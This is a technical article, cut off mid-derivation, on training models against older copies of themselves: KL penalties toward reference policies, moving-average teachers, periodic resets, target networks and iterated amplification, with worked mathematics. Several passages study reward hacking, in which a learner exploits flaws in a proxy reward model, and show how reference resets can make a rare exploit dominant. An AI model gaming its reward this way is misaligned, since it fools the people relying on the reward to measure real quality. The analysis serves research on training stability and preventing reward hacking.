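# Lagged self-copies as anchors in machine learning: reference policies, moving-average teachers, target networks and iterated amplification

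## What it means to train a model against an older copy of itself

Many machine-learning methods keep an older copy of a model and use it while they train the model. The copy may be a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from before training began, a more recent snapshot, or a running average of many. Some methods use the copy to compute the values the model learns to predict. Others penalise the model for behaving differently from the copy, use the copy as a teacher, or give it to a human supervisor as an assistant. An older copy used in any of these ways is an anchor. Deep reinforcement learning had adopted anchors by 2015. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that most systems that train language models on human preferences still penalise the model for moving away from an anchor.

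Anchors address two problems. The older one arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error using a numerical reward. Many such programs include a value estimator, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. The correct prediction isn't known, so the training target is the reward just received plus the estimator's own prediction for the next situation. An update that raises the prediction for one situation often raises it for the next as well, because both depend on the same weights. The target then rises too, and the estimates can grow without limit. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained controllers for more than 20 simulated physics tasks. They found that training the estimator directly on its own predictions was unstable in many environments, and they attributed the instability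 to this feedback loop.

The other problem is a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designers want. In preference training, the proxy is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one on paid labelers' choices of the best of four responses, then trained a version of GPT-2 to score well on it. For summarisation, their model trained with 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The team had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instruction against copying, and suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was quick.

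That failure is mild, since the copied sentences were mostly true. When training pushes harder on a proxy, the proxy score can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

### Policies, teachers and KL divergence

A policy is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action is either a whole response or the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training is on-policy when the model learns from responses it has just generated, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a file of human-written answers.

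Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. It gives the student much more information per response than a reward does. A reward may be a single number for hundreds of tokens, while a teacher gives, at every position, a probability for each entry in a vocabulary that can now hold about 150,000. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student.

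All of this needs a measure of how far one policy is from another, and the usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Suppose the older copy gave each of two responses, A and B, a probability of 0.5, and the learner now gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence of the learner from the copy is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

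where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the strict sense, and the order matters.

Preference training normally penalizes the KL divergence with the learner as the first argument and the older copy as the second. This order heavily penalizes a learner for favouring responses that the older copy almost never gave. If there are only two possible responses and the learner gives A a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 nats when the copy gave A a probability of 0.5, but 3.82 nats, about ten times as much, when the copy gave it 0.01. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the learner and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

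Ziegler and colleagues put the divergence into the reward itself:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the learner and ρ the original model. The original model is the reference policy, the one from which the penalty measures distance, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-response example with β = 1, response A loses 0.588 from its reward and response B gains 1.609. The penalty therefore works in both directions: it taxes what the learner has come to favour and subsidises what it has come to neglect. (The best policy under this reward is the reference policy reweighted towards high-scoring responses.)

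Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by up to 2% per update, to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

### Three ways to update the copy

Write θₜ for the learner's weights after t training steps and aₜ for the anchor's. A frozen anchor never changes:

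aₜ = θ₀.

A periodic reset, also called a hard refresh, copies the learner into the anchor every K steps and holds the anchor still in between:

aₜ = θₛ, where s is the last multiple of K.

A moving-average anchor (EMA, for exponential moving average) shifts a little at every step:

aₜ₊₁ = η × aₜ + (1 − η) × θₜ.

The quantity 1 − η is the update rate. This notation follows Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which used such an anchor in reinforcement learning for language models. Notation varies confusingly across papers. Lillicrap and colleagues write the update rate as τ, but Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues write it as α and use τ for the reset interval in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024).

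Suppose the learner moves by the same amount v at every step and the anchor is a moving average. Each step multiplies the gap between them by η and adds v, so the gap levels off at v / (1 − η). With η = 0.99 that is 100v, so the anchor ends up trailing the learner by the equivalent of 100 steps. The lag reaches about 63 steps' worth after 100 steps and 95 after 300. Zhang and Ba's equations give the same result when the penalty is switched off. When it is on, the penalty pulls the learner back towards the anchor and shortens the lag.

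| Rule | Steps behind the learner, at steady speed | Share of the starting weights left in the anchor after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | all of them, and growing | 100% |
| Periodic reset every K steps | between 0 and K | none as a separate component, once a reset has happened |
| Moving average, η = 0.99 | about 100 | about 0.004% |

As the last column shows, the moving average discounts old weights exponentially. The starting weights still make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps, but almost none of it after 1,000.

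Averaging the weights of two networks needs some justification, because the resulting network need not behave in a way that is halfway between them. Gorbatovski and colleagues justify it by noting that the learner and anchor start from the same weights, and they cite earlier work on merging such models.

Choosing the lag is a compromise. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation by Robert and Qader (2026), a frozen teacher goes out of date as the student improves, but a teacher that follows the student too closely absorbs the student's errors and stops correcting them. Published settings vary widely. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best moving-average results on one small model with update rates of 0.5 to 0.6, a lag of about two steps, while a reset interval of 512 steps also worked well. I would hesitate to treat a two-step lag and a frozen model as versions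 of the same safeguard, even though the penalty formula is the same.

### Four jobs for the copy

In value learning, a lagged copy of the estimator, called the target network, computes the values that the current estimator is trained to match. Lillicrap and colleagues kept slowly moving copies of both the estimator and the controller, so the targets changed slowly and the problem became more like ordinary supervised learning. This could delay learning, but they found that the gain in stability more than made up for it.

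In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older copy serves as the reference policy in the KL penalty. According to Lambert, this copy is most often the model after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer, and a copy of the model acts as the teacher by giving its own probabilities for each token in that answer. With the same weights and the same prompt, the copy's probabilities would match the student's exactly and provide no training signal, so the teacher's prompt also includes extra information, such as a worked solution or an error message. Robert and Qader describe two founding methods, one with a frozen teacher and one whose teacher can be a moving average.

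In iterated amplification, copies of the model form part of the overseer that trains it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. A human splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the human combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate this combined system, and the process repeats as the model improves. In the experiments, which used five toy algorithmic tasks, a hand-written program took the human's place, and the copies' weights were averaged over about 1,000 batches for stability.

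When the older copy is used in a penalty, the training signal comes from a reward model or a checker, and the copy only limits how far that signal can move the learner. In the other three uses, as a target network, a teacher or an assistant to the overseer, the copy contributes to the signal itself, so the learner can pick up the copy's mistakes directly.

### Stability and preservation

People often call anchored training "conservative". This can mean that optimisation is stable, with slowly changing targets, small individual updates and no divergence. It can also mean that the finished model keeps the abilities, habits or values of the earlier one. Watching the training run is enough to check for stability, but finding out what the model has kept requires comparing it with the starting model on the behaviour that matters.

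The literature often doesn't distinguish between the two purposes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists the usual reasons for a KL penalty together, as stabilising results, preserving fluency and mitigating reward hacking (scoring well on the reward by exploiting its flaws). Zhang and Ba separate the purposes by period and use. KL penalties were first used to keep training stable, and later to limit reward hacking in preference training. In training for reasoning, they help to preserve what the base model could already do.

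*Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (2019) uses two KL terms of identical form. One compares the learner with a slowly moving average of its own past weights, to prevent abrupt changes in performance. The other compares it with a separate policy that the designers have reason to trust, in this case one trained to imitate demonstrations. Only the second term refers to particular behaviour worth keeping. Classical reinforcement learning and language-model practice differ in a similar way. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that classical PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm) typically compares the policy with the one from the previous iteration, while preference training almost always compares it with the initial fine-tuned model.

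Stable training can still carry a learner far from where it began, as the two-response example shows. The learner's probability of response A starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and finally 0.9, with the anchor reset after each move. The four moves have divergences of 0.020, 0.022, 0.026 and 0.037 nats from the most recent anchor. These add up to 0.104, but the learner ends 0.368 nats from its starting point. After the final reset the measured divergence is zero, and nothing in the procedure would have stopped the learner from going on to 0.99. A moving average has the same weakness. If the learner moves at a steady speed, the gap between it and the average stays at 100 steps' worth of movement, whether it has taken 1,000 steps or 100,000.

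The two aims sometimes conflict. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a long training run on reasoning problems in which scores on programming contests suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress stalled while the divergence from the reference policy rose sharply. Replacing the reference with a newer copy of the model and clearing the optimiser's internal state (its running record of past updates) made further training effective, but from then on the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model. Because the two changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

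Moving the reference has a less obvious drawback when the reward is a learned model. Ziegler and colleagues used their penalty partly to keep the learner in the region where the reward model's scores were valid. They had trained the reward model, at least at first, on responses from the original model, so staying close to the original model helped keep the learner in that region. Staying close to a newer reference doesn't do this unless people also label newer responses, as they did in some of the runs.

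Training against a frozen anchor always measures distance from the original model. Whether that preserves anything valuable depends first on what the original model was like. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tests, the original model wrote accurate summaries in only 6 of 30 cases on each dataset, a level of accuracy not worth preserving.

It also depends on which properties the divergence measures. During the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model sought the worst possible ratings while the penalty still kept it close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, fluently and whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after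 training had finished. The accident shows that a penalty towards an earlier model can preserve that model's command of English and very little else about its behavior. It happened once, with no comparison run, so it can't be used to estimate how often a penalty fails in this way.

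## The mathematics of a penalty toward a frozen or moving reference

When the reference stays frozen, a KL penalty gives a training problem with an exact solution. For a single prompt, the learner π has to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖ρ),

where E_π[r(y)] is the learner's average reward and ρ is the reference policy. The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference, multiplies it by an exponential in the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

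π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Theorists call this an exponential tilt of the reference. The proof is short, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out a version of it. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective makes ρ cancel, which leaves

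E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖ρ) = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every learner. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the one best policy. Penalised training therefore has a fixed target, and the only way to improve the objective is to reduce the learner's divergence from it.

In an example with two responses, the reference gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1. B's weight becomes 0.1 × e ≈ 0.272 and A's stays at 0.9, so the best policy gives B a probability of 0.272 / 1.172 ≈ 0.232. This policy scores ln 1.172 ≈ 0.159 on the objective, compared with 0.1 for staying at the reference. Always answering B would score 1 − ln 10 ≈ −1.30, because the penalty of 2.30 exceeds the reward of 1.

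The formula also limits how far any single response's probability can move from the frozen reference. If rewards span a range R, that probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of exp(R/β). This limit loosens quickly as β falls. With R = 1, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1, which is a tight limit, but about 485 million at β = 0.05, where the reference gives very little protection.

### Resetting the reference

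Now suppose that training reaches its optimum, copies the result into the reference, and starts again with the same reward and the same β. The next round multiplies every probability by exp(r/β) once more. After k rounds,

πₖ(y) ∝ ρ(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/(β/k)).

If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, k rounds with a penalty of β produce the best policy for one round against the original model with a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore end where a single round at β = 0.1 would end, provided every round is solved exactly. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both give this result. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the same kind of optimum for diffusion models, the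 technology behind many image generators, and notes that repeated updates to the reference can accumulate tilt toward high reward there too.

Continuing the two-response example gives these figures:

| Round | Probability of B | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) | Divergence from the original (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.115 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.117 | 1.004 |
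| 4 | 0.858 | 0.076 | 1.584 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.037 | 1.958 |

Hoeffding's lemma limits the divergence from the latest reference to at most (R/β)²/8 in each round, which is 0.125 nats here. This limit doesn't apply to the total divergence from the original. Each round adds exactly 1 to the log odds of B against A, however many rounds have gone before. In this example the total can't exceed ln 10 = 2.3 nats, but only because the original gave B a probability of one in ten. If the original had given B a probability of one in a billion, the limit would be 20.7 nats, and B would become more likely than A after 21 rounds with the same β and reward advantage.

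Resets can amplify only what the original model could already produce. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* points out that if a response starts with a probability of exactly zero, no number of rounds will reach it. Language models almost never assign an exact zero, so in practice this limits the speed of drift more than its direction.

The reward and β can differ between rounds. If round i uses reward rᵢ and penalty coefficient βᵢ, the exponents add, and the final policy is the original policy multiplied by exp(Σ rᵢ/βᵢ) and renormalized. Retraining the reward model between rounds therefore doesn't remove the effect of earlier reward models, which persists unless later rewards offset it.

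It is possible to keep part of the penalty on the original model while the rest follows the learner. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum for a penalty split among several references: a weighted geometric mean of the references, tilted by the reward as before. Put a share w of the penalty on the frozen original and 1 − w on the latest policy, and write xₖ for the exponent by which round k has tilted the original. The formula then gives

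xₖ₊₁ = (1 − w) × xₖ + r/β,

which levels off at r/(wβ). In the two-response example with w = 0.2, the probability of B goes 0.23, 0.40, 0.56 and so on, but never passes 0.94, where five full resets would have put it. Any permanent share for the original model, however small, turns unlimited movement into limited movement. The limit is the one that a frozen reference would impose with a penalty of wβ, so a share of 1% allows a hundred times the tilt.

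### What a moving average does

A moving-average anchor has no rounds to solve, so the analysis must follow the weights step by step. Zhang and Ba do this for a learner that takes steps of size α along the reward gradient g, the direction in weight space that raises the reward fastest. When the learner and the anchor are close, the KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the gap between them, so the penalty pulls the learner back in proportion to the gap.

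Write δₜ = θₜ − aₜ for that gap, which Zhang and Ba call the lag. Their equations are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αg − αβFδₜ

δₜ₊₁ = (η − αβF)δₜ + αg.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities. The derivation assumes that the lag is small enough for the quadratic approximation and that g and F change very slowly over the steps considered. The reward gradient depends on the learner's current outputs, so neither assumption can hold for a whole training run, and the equations describe only stretches of one.

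Along each principal direction of F, the matrix acts as a single number λ, and every step multiplies the old lag by η − αβλ. The lag settles down if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. In practice that means

αβλ < 1 + η

for the largest λ. Below η the lag approaches its final value smoothly, between η and 1 + η it overshoots back and forth on the way, and above 1 + η the overshoots grow. Setting η = 1 in the same formula gives the limit for a frozen anchor, which is 2. With η = 0.99 the limit is 1.99. In this model, then, a moving anchor tolerates slightly less than a frozen one before training becomes unstable. Its advantages have to come from somewhere else.

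The contrast with a frozen anchor is clearest in one dimension with a constant gradient. The frozen anchor stops the learner where the pull of the penalty equals the push of the reward, at a distance of

g/(βλ)

from the starting point. With a moving average, the lag settles at αg/(1 − η + αβλ), and substituting that into the equation for θ shows that the learner keeps moving. Its speed is the unpenalised speed αg multiplied by

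(1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ).

With α = 0.01, g = 1, βλ = 1 and η = 0.99, the learner would move 0.01 per step without a penalty. With a penalty toward the moving average, it settles at half that speed, 0.005 per step. The same equations also cover periodic resets. Between resets, the learner moves towards the stopping point set by the frozen anchor, and each reset moves that point.

| Steps | No penalty | Frozen anchor | Reset every 100 steps | Moving average, η = 0.99 |
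| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 6.34 | 5.25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 63.4 | 50.3 |

For the first hundred steps, the three anchors are hard to tell apart. After 10,000 steps, the learner with the moving average is 50 times as far from its starting point as the one with the frozen anchor, even though β has been the same throughout. A short pilot run would therefore be almost no help in determining which anchor keeps a model near its starting point.

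Making the penalty ten times stronger cuts the moving-average learner to 9% of the unpenalised speed. Making the average ten times slower, with η = 0.999, has the same effect, because the slowdown depends only on the ratio αβλ/(1 − η). The penalty slows learning most in weight directions where λ is large, meaning that a small change in the weights alters behaviour a great deal. Where λ is near zero, it hardly slows learning at all, and a learner with a frozen anchor also moves a long way before it stops.

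A penalty toward a moving-average anchor changes the speed and path of training, but the points where training can finally stop are the same as with no penalty. This result is exact. If the learner comes to rest, the anchor catches up with it, and both the divergence between them and the penalty's pull fall to zero. Only the reward gradient then acts on the learner, so the learner can stay at rest only if that gradient is also zero.

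### Coverage collapse

Training with k resets has the same optimum as one round at β/k, provided every round converges. The clearest theoretical case for moving the reference, instead of just lowering β, concerns how training reaches that optimum.

Huang and colleagues study how often a policy produces a best response, meaning one with the highest available reward. Their measure, response coverage, is the expected number of samples needed to draw one, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. A model that answers each prompt correctly one time in six has a coverage of 6. A learner that trains on its own samples needs low coverage throughout training, since it can't learn from a correct answer it never writes.

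They prove that good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee this. The algorithm in the theorem is REINFORCE, plain gradient ascent on expected reward, with or without a KL penalty towards the frozen original. For any accuracy ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, on which the original model gives the best response one time in six. Before the learner can come within ε of the highest reward and stay there, it has to pass through a stage at which the probability of the best response is roughly exp(−1/(4√ε)). The number of steps is at least

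exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630α√ε).

The theorem covers every value of β, including zero, and every step size α up to 1/5. It assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise does not affect the result. With ε = 0.0001 and α = 1/5, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward, would need only a few draws to find the best response.

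The construction is simple enough to follow by hand. The best response has reward 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3. About 1/ε worthless responses, with reward 0, share the remaining half. The policy keeps a score for each response, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Without a penalty, gradient ascent changes each score by

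α × (probability of the response) × (its reward − the average reward).

With ε = 0.01, the average reward starts at 0.49. The best response's score rises in proportion to 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085, and the runner-up's in proportion to 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16. The runner-up's score rises almost twice as fast, despite its lower reward, because that response was twice as common. As the runner-up takes over, the average reward climbs to nearly 0.97, leaving the best response only 0.03 better than average. The update multiplies that small advantage by the best response's tiny probability, so the learner barely changes. Expected reward rises at every step, so the problem would not show up in a reward curve.

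A penalty toward the original model pulls the lost response back only weakly, because β can be no larger than 3ε/ln 4, or 0.022 in this case, if the final policy is to come within ε of the highest reward. When the best response has become a thousand times rarer than it was in the original model, this penalty adds only 0.15 to its effective reward, and the update multiplies that by a probability of 0.00017. A much stronger penalty would prevent the collapse, but its optimum would be too close to the original model.

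How much this matters depends on the gap between the two good responses. In the worst-case problem with ε = 0.0001, a learner stuck on the runner-up earns 0.9997 instead of 1, which is a small loss. Huang and colleagues also tested a more realistic gap, where the best response had reward 1 and probability 1/16, the runner-up had reward 0.8 and probability 1/3, and there were 100 worthless responses. With a frozen reference and the strongest penalty that still left a reward of 0.99 comfortably within reach, exact gradient ascent took 7,364 steps to reach it. Resetting the reference every 100 steps cut this to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps cut it to 520. These gains are useful but far from exponential, and they come from a small problem with one prompt and three kinds of response.

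Their remedy is approximate policy mirror descent. It repeats two operations: copy the current policy into the reference, then train for a while on the reward with a penalty towards that reference. If every round finds its exact optimum, the policies follow the path derived earlier, and the probability of the best responses never falls. After t rounds the gap to the highest reward is at most β ln(C)/t, where C is the original model's coverage. (Huang and colleagues write η for 1/β, which has nothing to do with the moving-average coefficient.)

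Intuitively, each round is an easy problem because the learner's target is close to where it starts, so the best responses can't become rare on the way. The penalty can therefore stay strong in every round, with β about the same size as the rewards, while repeated resets let the learner move far from its original starting point. In the experiment just described, the runs with resets used a β about 30 times as large as the run with a frozen reference. A stronger penalty made learning faster, the opposite of what one would expect with a fixed anchor.

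Real training never solves a round exactly, so the central theorem allows for errors. If each of T rounds ends within

1 / (64 × C × T² × ln(eT))

nats of its exact optimum, the final gap is at most β ln(2C)/T. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best responses at least half as often as the original did.

The theorem's conditions are strict. For C = 6, β = 1 and a final gap of 0.01, it requires 249 rounds, each accurate to about 6 billionths of a nat, and "most prompts" means at least 80% of them. Huang and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly take between one and four gradient steps per round, and often use either no penalty or one suited to a fixed reference. They advise treating each round as a small problem to be solved properly, because errors compound from one round to the next.

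The resulting bound on total training steps assumes a softmax linear policy, in which the learner adjusts only a set of weights on fixed features, and a reward that is linear in the same features. For a version of PPO with resets, the number of steps then grows as 1/ε³, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage over a frozen reference appears only at high accuracy. At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is 10¹², while the frozen reference needs at least 57 billion steps. At ε = 0.00001, 1/ε³ is 10¹⁵, while the frozen reference needs more than 10³⁴. The analysis also treats a whole response as one unit, and large networks change their features during training, so I don't think we can use it to estimate how much a particular language model would gain.

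Huang and colleagues' proofs give different roles to PPO's clipping rule and the KL penalty, which practitioners often treat as substitutes. The clipping rule stops rewarding the learner for raising a sampled response's probability beyond a set ratio. In the proofs, clipping reduces the number of samples that training needs, while the penalty keeps each round's problem easy. Many recent recipes keep the clipping and drop the penalty, but whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse is still an open question.

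"Preserving coverage" protects only the responses with the highest reward. Under exact resets, the probability of every other response eventually goes to zero, even if its reward is only slightly below the highest or it has good qualities that the reward didn't measure.

### Averaging errors

Moving the reference has another benefit when the learner works from noisy estimates. In *Leverage the Average* (2020), Vieillard and colleagues analyse approximate value iteration, in which a program repeatedly re-estimates the future reward from each action and then updates its policy. They penalise each new policy for diverging from the previous one.

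The calculation is the one for resets with a different reward in each round. If qⱼ is the value estimate in round j, the exponents add up, and a policy that started out uniform becomes

πₖ(y) ∝ exp((q₁(y) + q₂(y) + … + qₖ(y))/β).

The program acts on the sum of all its past estimates, which ranks the actions the same way as their average. With a frozen reference, the policy would depend only on the latest estimate.

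Suppose action B is truly better than A by 1, and each round's estimate of the difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. A policy that relies on one estimate will favour the wrong action 37% of the time. After 100 rounds, the sum of the estimates has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, so the chance of favouring the wrong action drops to about 0.04%.

*Leverage the Average* turns this into a performance bound that depends on the size of the averaged errors, so errors that point in different directions cancel. Averaging also slows convergence, because poor early estimates stay in the average and fade only as 1/k. The theorem assumes exact policy updates, which a neural network can only approximate.

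Errors cancel only if they differ from round to round. If every estimate understates B by 2, the estimated difference is −1 each time. After 100 rounds the program chooses A with near certainty, and the penalty toward the previous policy has only delayed the mistake.

Adding an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy spread out, changes the plain average of errors into a moving average. An entropy bonus equals a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, up to a constant, so adding one is another way to keep a share w of the total penalty on a frozen reference. Each round then multiplies the influence of older estimates by 1 − w. With w = 0.2, only about the last five rounds have much influence. The frozen share stops the policy from drifting without limit, but it also shrinks the influence of old estimates, so a designer can't combine a firm limit on movement with averaging over many rounds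 to cancel errors.

### Reaching the highest reward can be the wrong goal

Huang and colleagues define the best responses by the reward and count the learner as successful when its average reward is close to the maximum. This test is reasonable if the reward comes from a reliable checker, such as one that compares a numerical answer with the known one, but it is the wrong test if the reward is a flawed proxy, because the response with the highest score may be the one scored least accurately.

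Whether resets are desirable in this construction depends on what the reward stands for. Suppose the runner-up is an honest answer and the response with reward 1 exploits a flaw in a reward model. The mathematics would be the same, but coverage collapse would keep the learner on the honest answer for billions of steps, and resets would take it efficiently to the exploit.

The β/k equivalence also means that resetting the reference can make a rare exploit common. Suppose the original model is a million times less likely to give an exploit than an honest answer, the proxy scores the exploit higher by 1, and β = 0.1. The exploit then appears in 2% of answers after one round and in 99.8% after a reset and a second round.

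Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest why resets might still help with a flawed reward. They argue that exploits often sit at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where small changes to a response change its score a lot. If true quality varies smoothly, these jumps in the score must be errors, and training that settles in flatter regions will meet fewer of them. In their experiments, resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. However, their proof concerns flatness and does not cover resets themselves. It also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. Nor do they rule out that training may settle in a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

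## Target networks: what a lagged copy does for value learning

If a reference policy follows the learner, there is no fixed limit on how far the learner can move. This is not a drawback in value learning, because the learner, which estimates future reward, usually starts from random weights and its first predictions are worthless. A lagged copy is useful here only if it makes training less likely to fail before the predictions become good.

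The usual way to train an estimator partly on its own predictions is temporal-difference (TD) learning. If the program moves from a state s, such as a position in a game, to a state s′ and receives a reward r, the target for the prediction v(s) is r + γ × v(s′). The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If v(s) = 5, r = 1, v(s′) = 6 and γ = 0.9, the target is 6.4 and the error is 1.4. The program then moves the weights w to shrink the error:

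w ← w + α × (r + γ v(s′) − v(s)) × ∇v(s).

Here α is the step size and ∇v(s) is the direction in weight space that raises v(s) fastest. The update treats the target as a fixed number, even though the target depends on the same weights.

This doesn't diverge when every state has its own stored value. Divergence requires three conditions together, usually called the deadly triad and listed in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. They are function approximation, which makes states share weights; bootstrapping, which uses the estimator's own predictions in its targets; and off-policy data, which may cover some states far less often than the policy being evaluated would visit them. If the data are on-policy and the estimator is linear (a weighted sum of fixed features), TD learning provably converges.

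### Two states and one weight

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the failure with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first state has a feature of 1 and the second a feature of 2, so with a single weight w their values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, which makes w = 0 the correct answer. Suppose the program updates only the first state. Its target is γ × 2w, its prediction is w, and the update becomes

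w ← w + α(2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ − 1)) × w.

For any γ above 0.5, the multiplier exceeds 1, so the weight grows at every step. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, it grows by 9.8% per step and reaches a million times its initial value after 148 steps.

Updates at the second state would supply the missing correction. If that state leads back to itself, each update there changes w by −4α(1 − γ)w. At γ = 0.99 this is −0.04αw, while each update at the first state changes w by +0.98αw, so it takes about 25 updates at the second state to offset one at the first. A policy that stays in the second state for a long time provides them, but an off-policy data set may not.

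Now take the targets from a frozen copy with weight w̄. The target stays at 2γw̄ while the learner trains, and after k steps the learner's weight is

(2γ − (2γ − 1)(1 − α)ᵏ) × w̄.

If the learner fits the target fully before each refresh, the last term vanishes and every refresh multiplies the weight by 2γ. This again exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5, as does the multiplier for every smaller k. Refreshing every 100 steps postpones the millionfold error from step 148 to about step 2,000. A moving-average copy with η = 0.99 postpones it to about step 1,600, but neither kind of lag can stop the divergence here.

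### A case that lag does cure

A three-state example shows the opposite result. The first state has the value w₁ and the second w₂, and both lead to a third with the value 2w₁ − 2w₂. Rewards are zero and γ is 0.99. The program updates the first state nine times as often as the second and never updates the third.

Ordinary TD learning diverges here at any step size. Raising w₁ raises the value of the third state, which raises the target for w₁, and the corrections through w₂ are too rare to offset this. If a frozen copy supplies the targets and the weights are fully fitted to them, the first two states share one target, so w₁ and w₂ end up equal. This makes the third state's value zero after the refresh, and the next round of fitting sets both weights to zero, the correct answer.

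Full fitting works because the number of visits to each state no longer matters, as long as the program visited both. With partial fitting, uneven visits still have some effect. For the average update with α = 0.1, training diverges if the program refreshes the copy every 67 steps or fewer, and converges if it refreshes every 68 steps or more.

### What the convergence theorems require

In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) analyse this procedure, which they call partially fitted policy evaluation, for linear estimators and neural networks. They treat each block of k steps between refreshes as one update of the copy and ask whether that update brings the copy closer to a solution.

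The answer depends on two Jacobians, matrices that describe how the update changes when the weights change. H measures how strongly the learner's own prediction pulls the update back towards the target, and J measures how strongly a change in the copy moves the target. In the two-state example these are single numbers, H = 1 and J = 2γ. Ordinary TD learning depends on the difference J − H, which is 2γ − 1, while full fitting depends on the ratio J/H, which is 2γ. With many weights, the matrix version of the ratio can shrink errors in every direction even when the difference amplifies them in some, as the three-state example shows.

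If the step size decays towards zero in the standard way, the copy does not improve stability. The learner barely moves away from the copy within each block, so k steps towards a frozen target amount to k steps of ordinary TD learning. Stability then depends only on J − H, regardless of the refresh interval.

Practitioners commonly keep the step size well above zero, and here the interval does matter. Fellows and colleagues bound the factor by which a whole block multiplies the error:

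C = q × T + (1 + q) × F, where q = |1 − αλ|ᵏ⁻¹.

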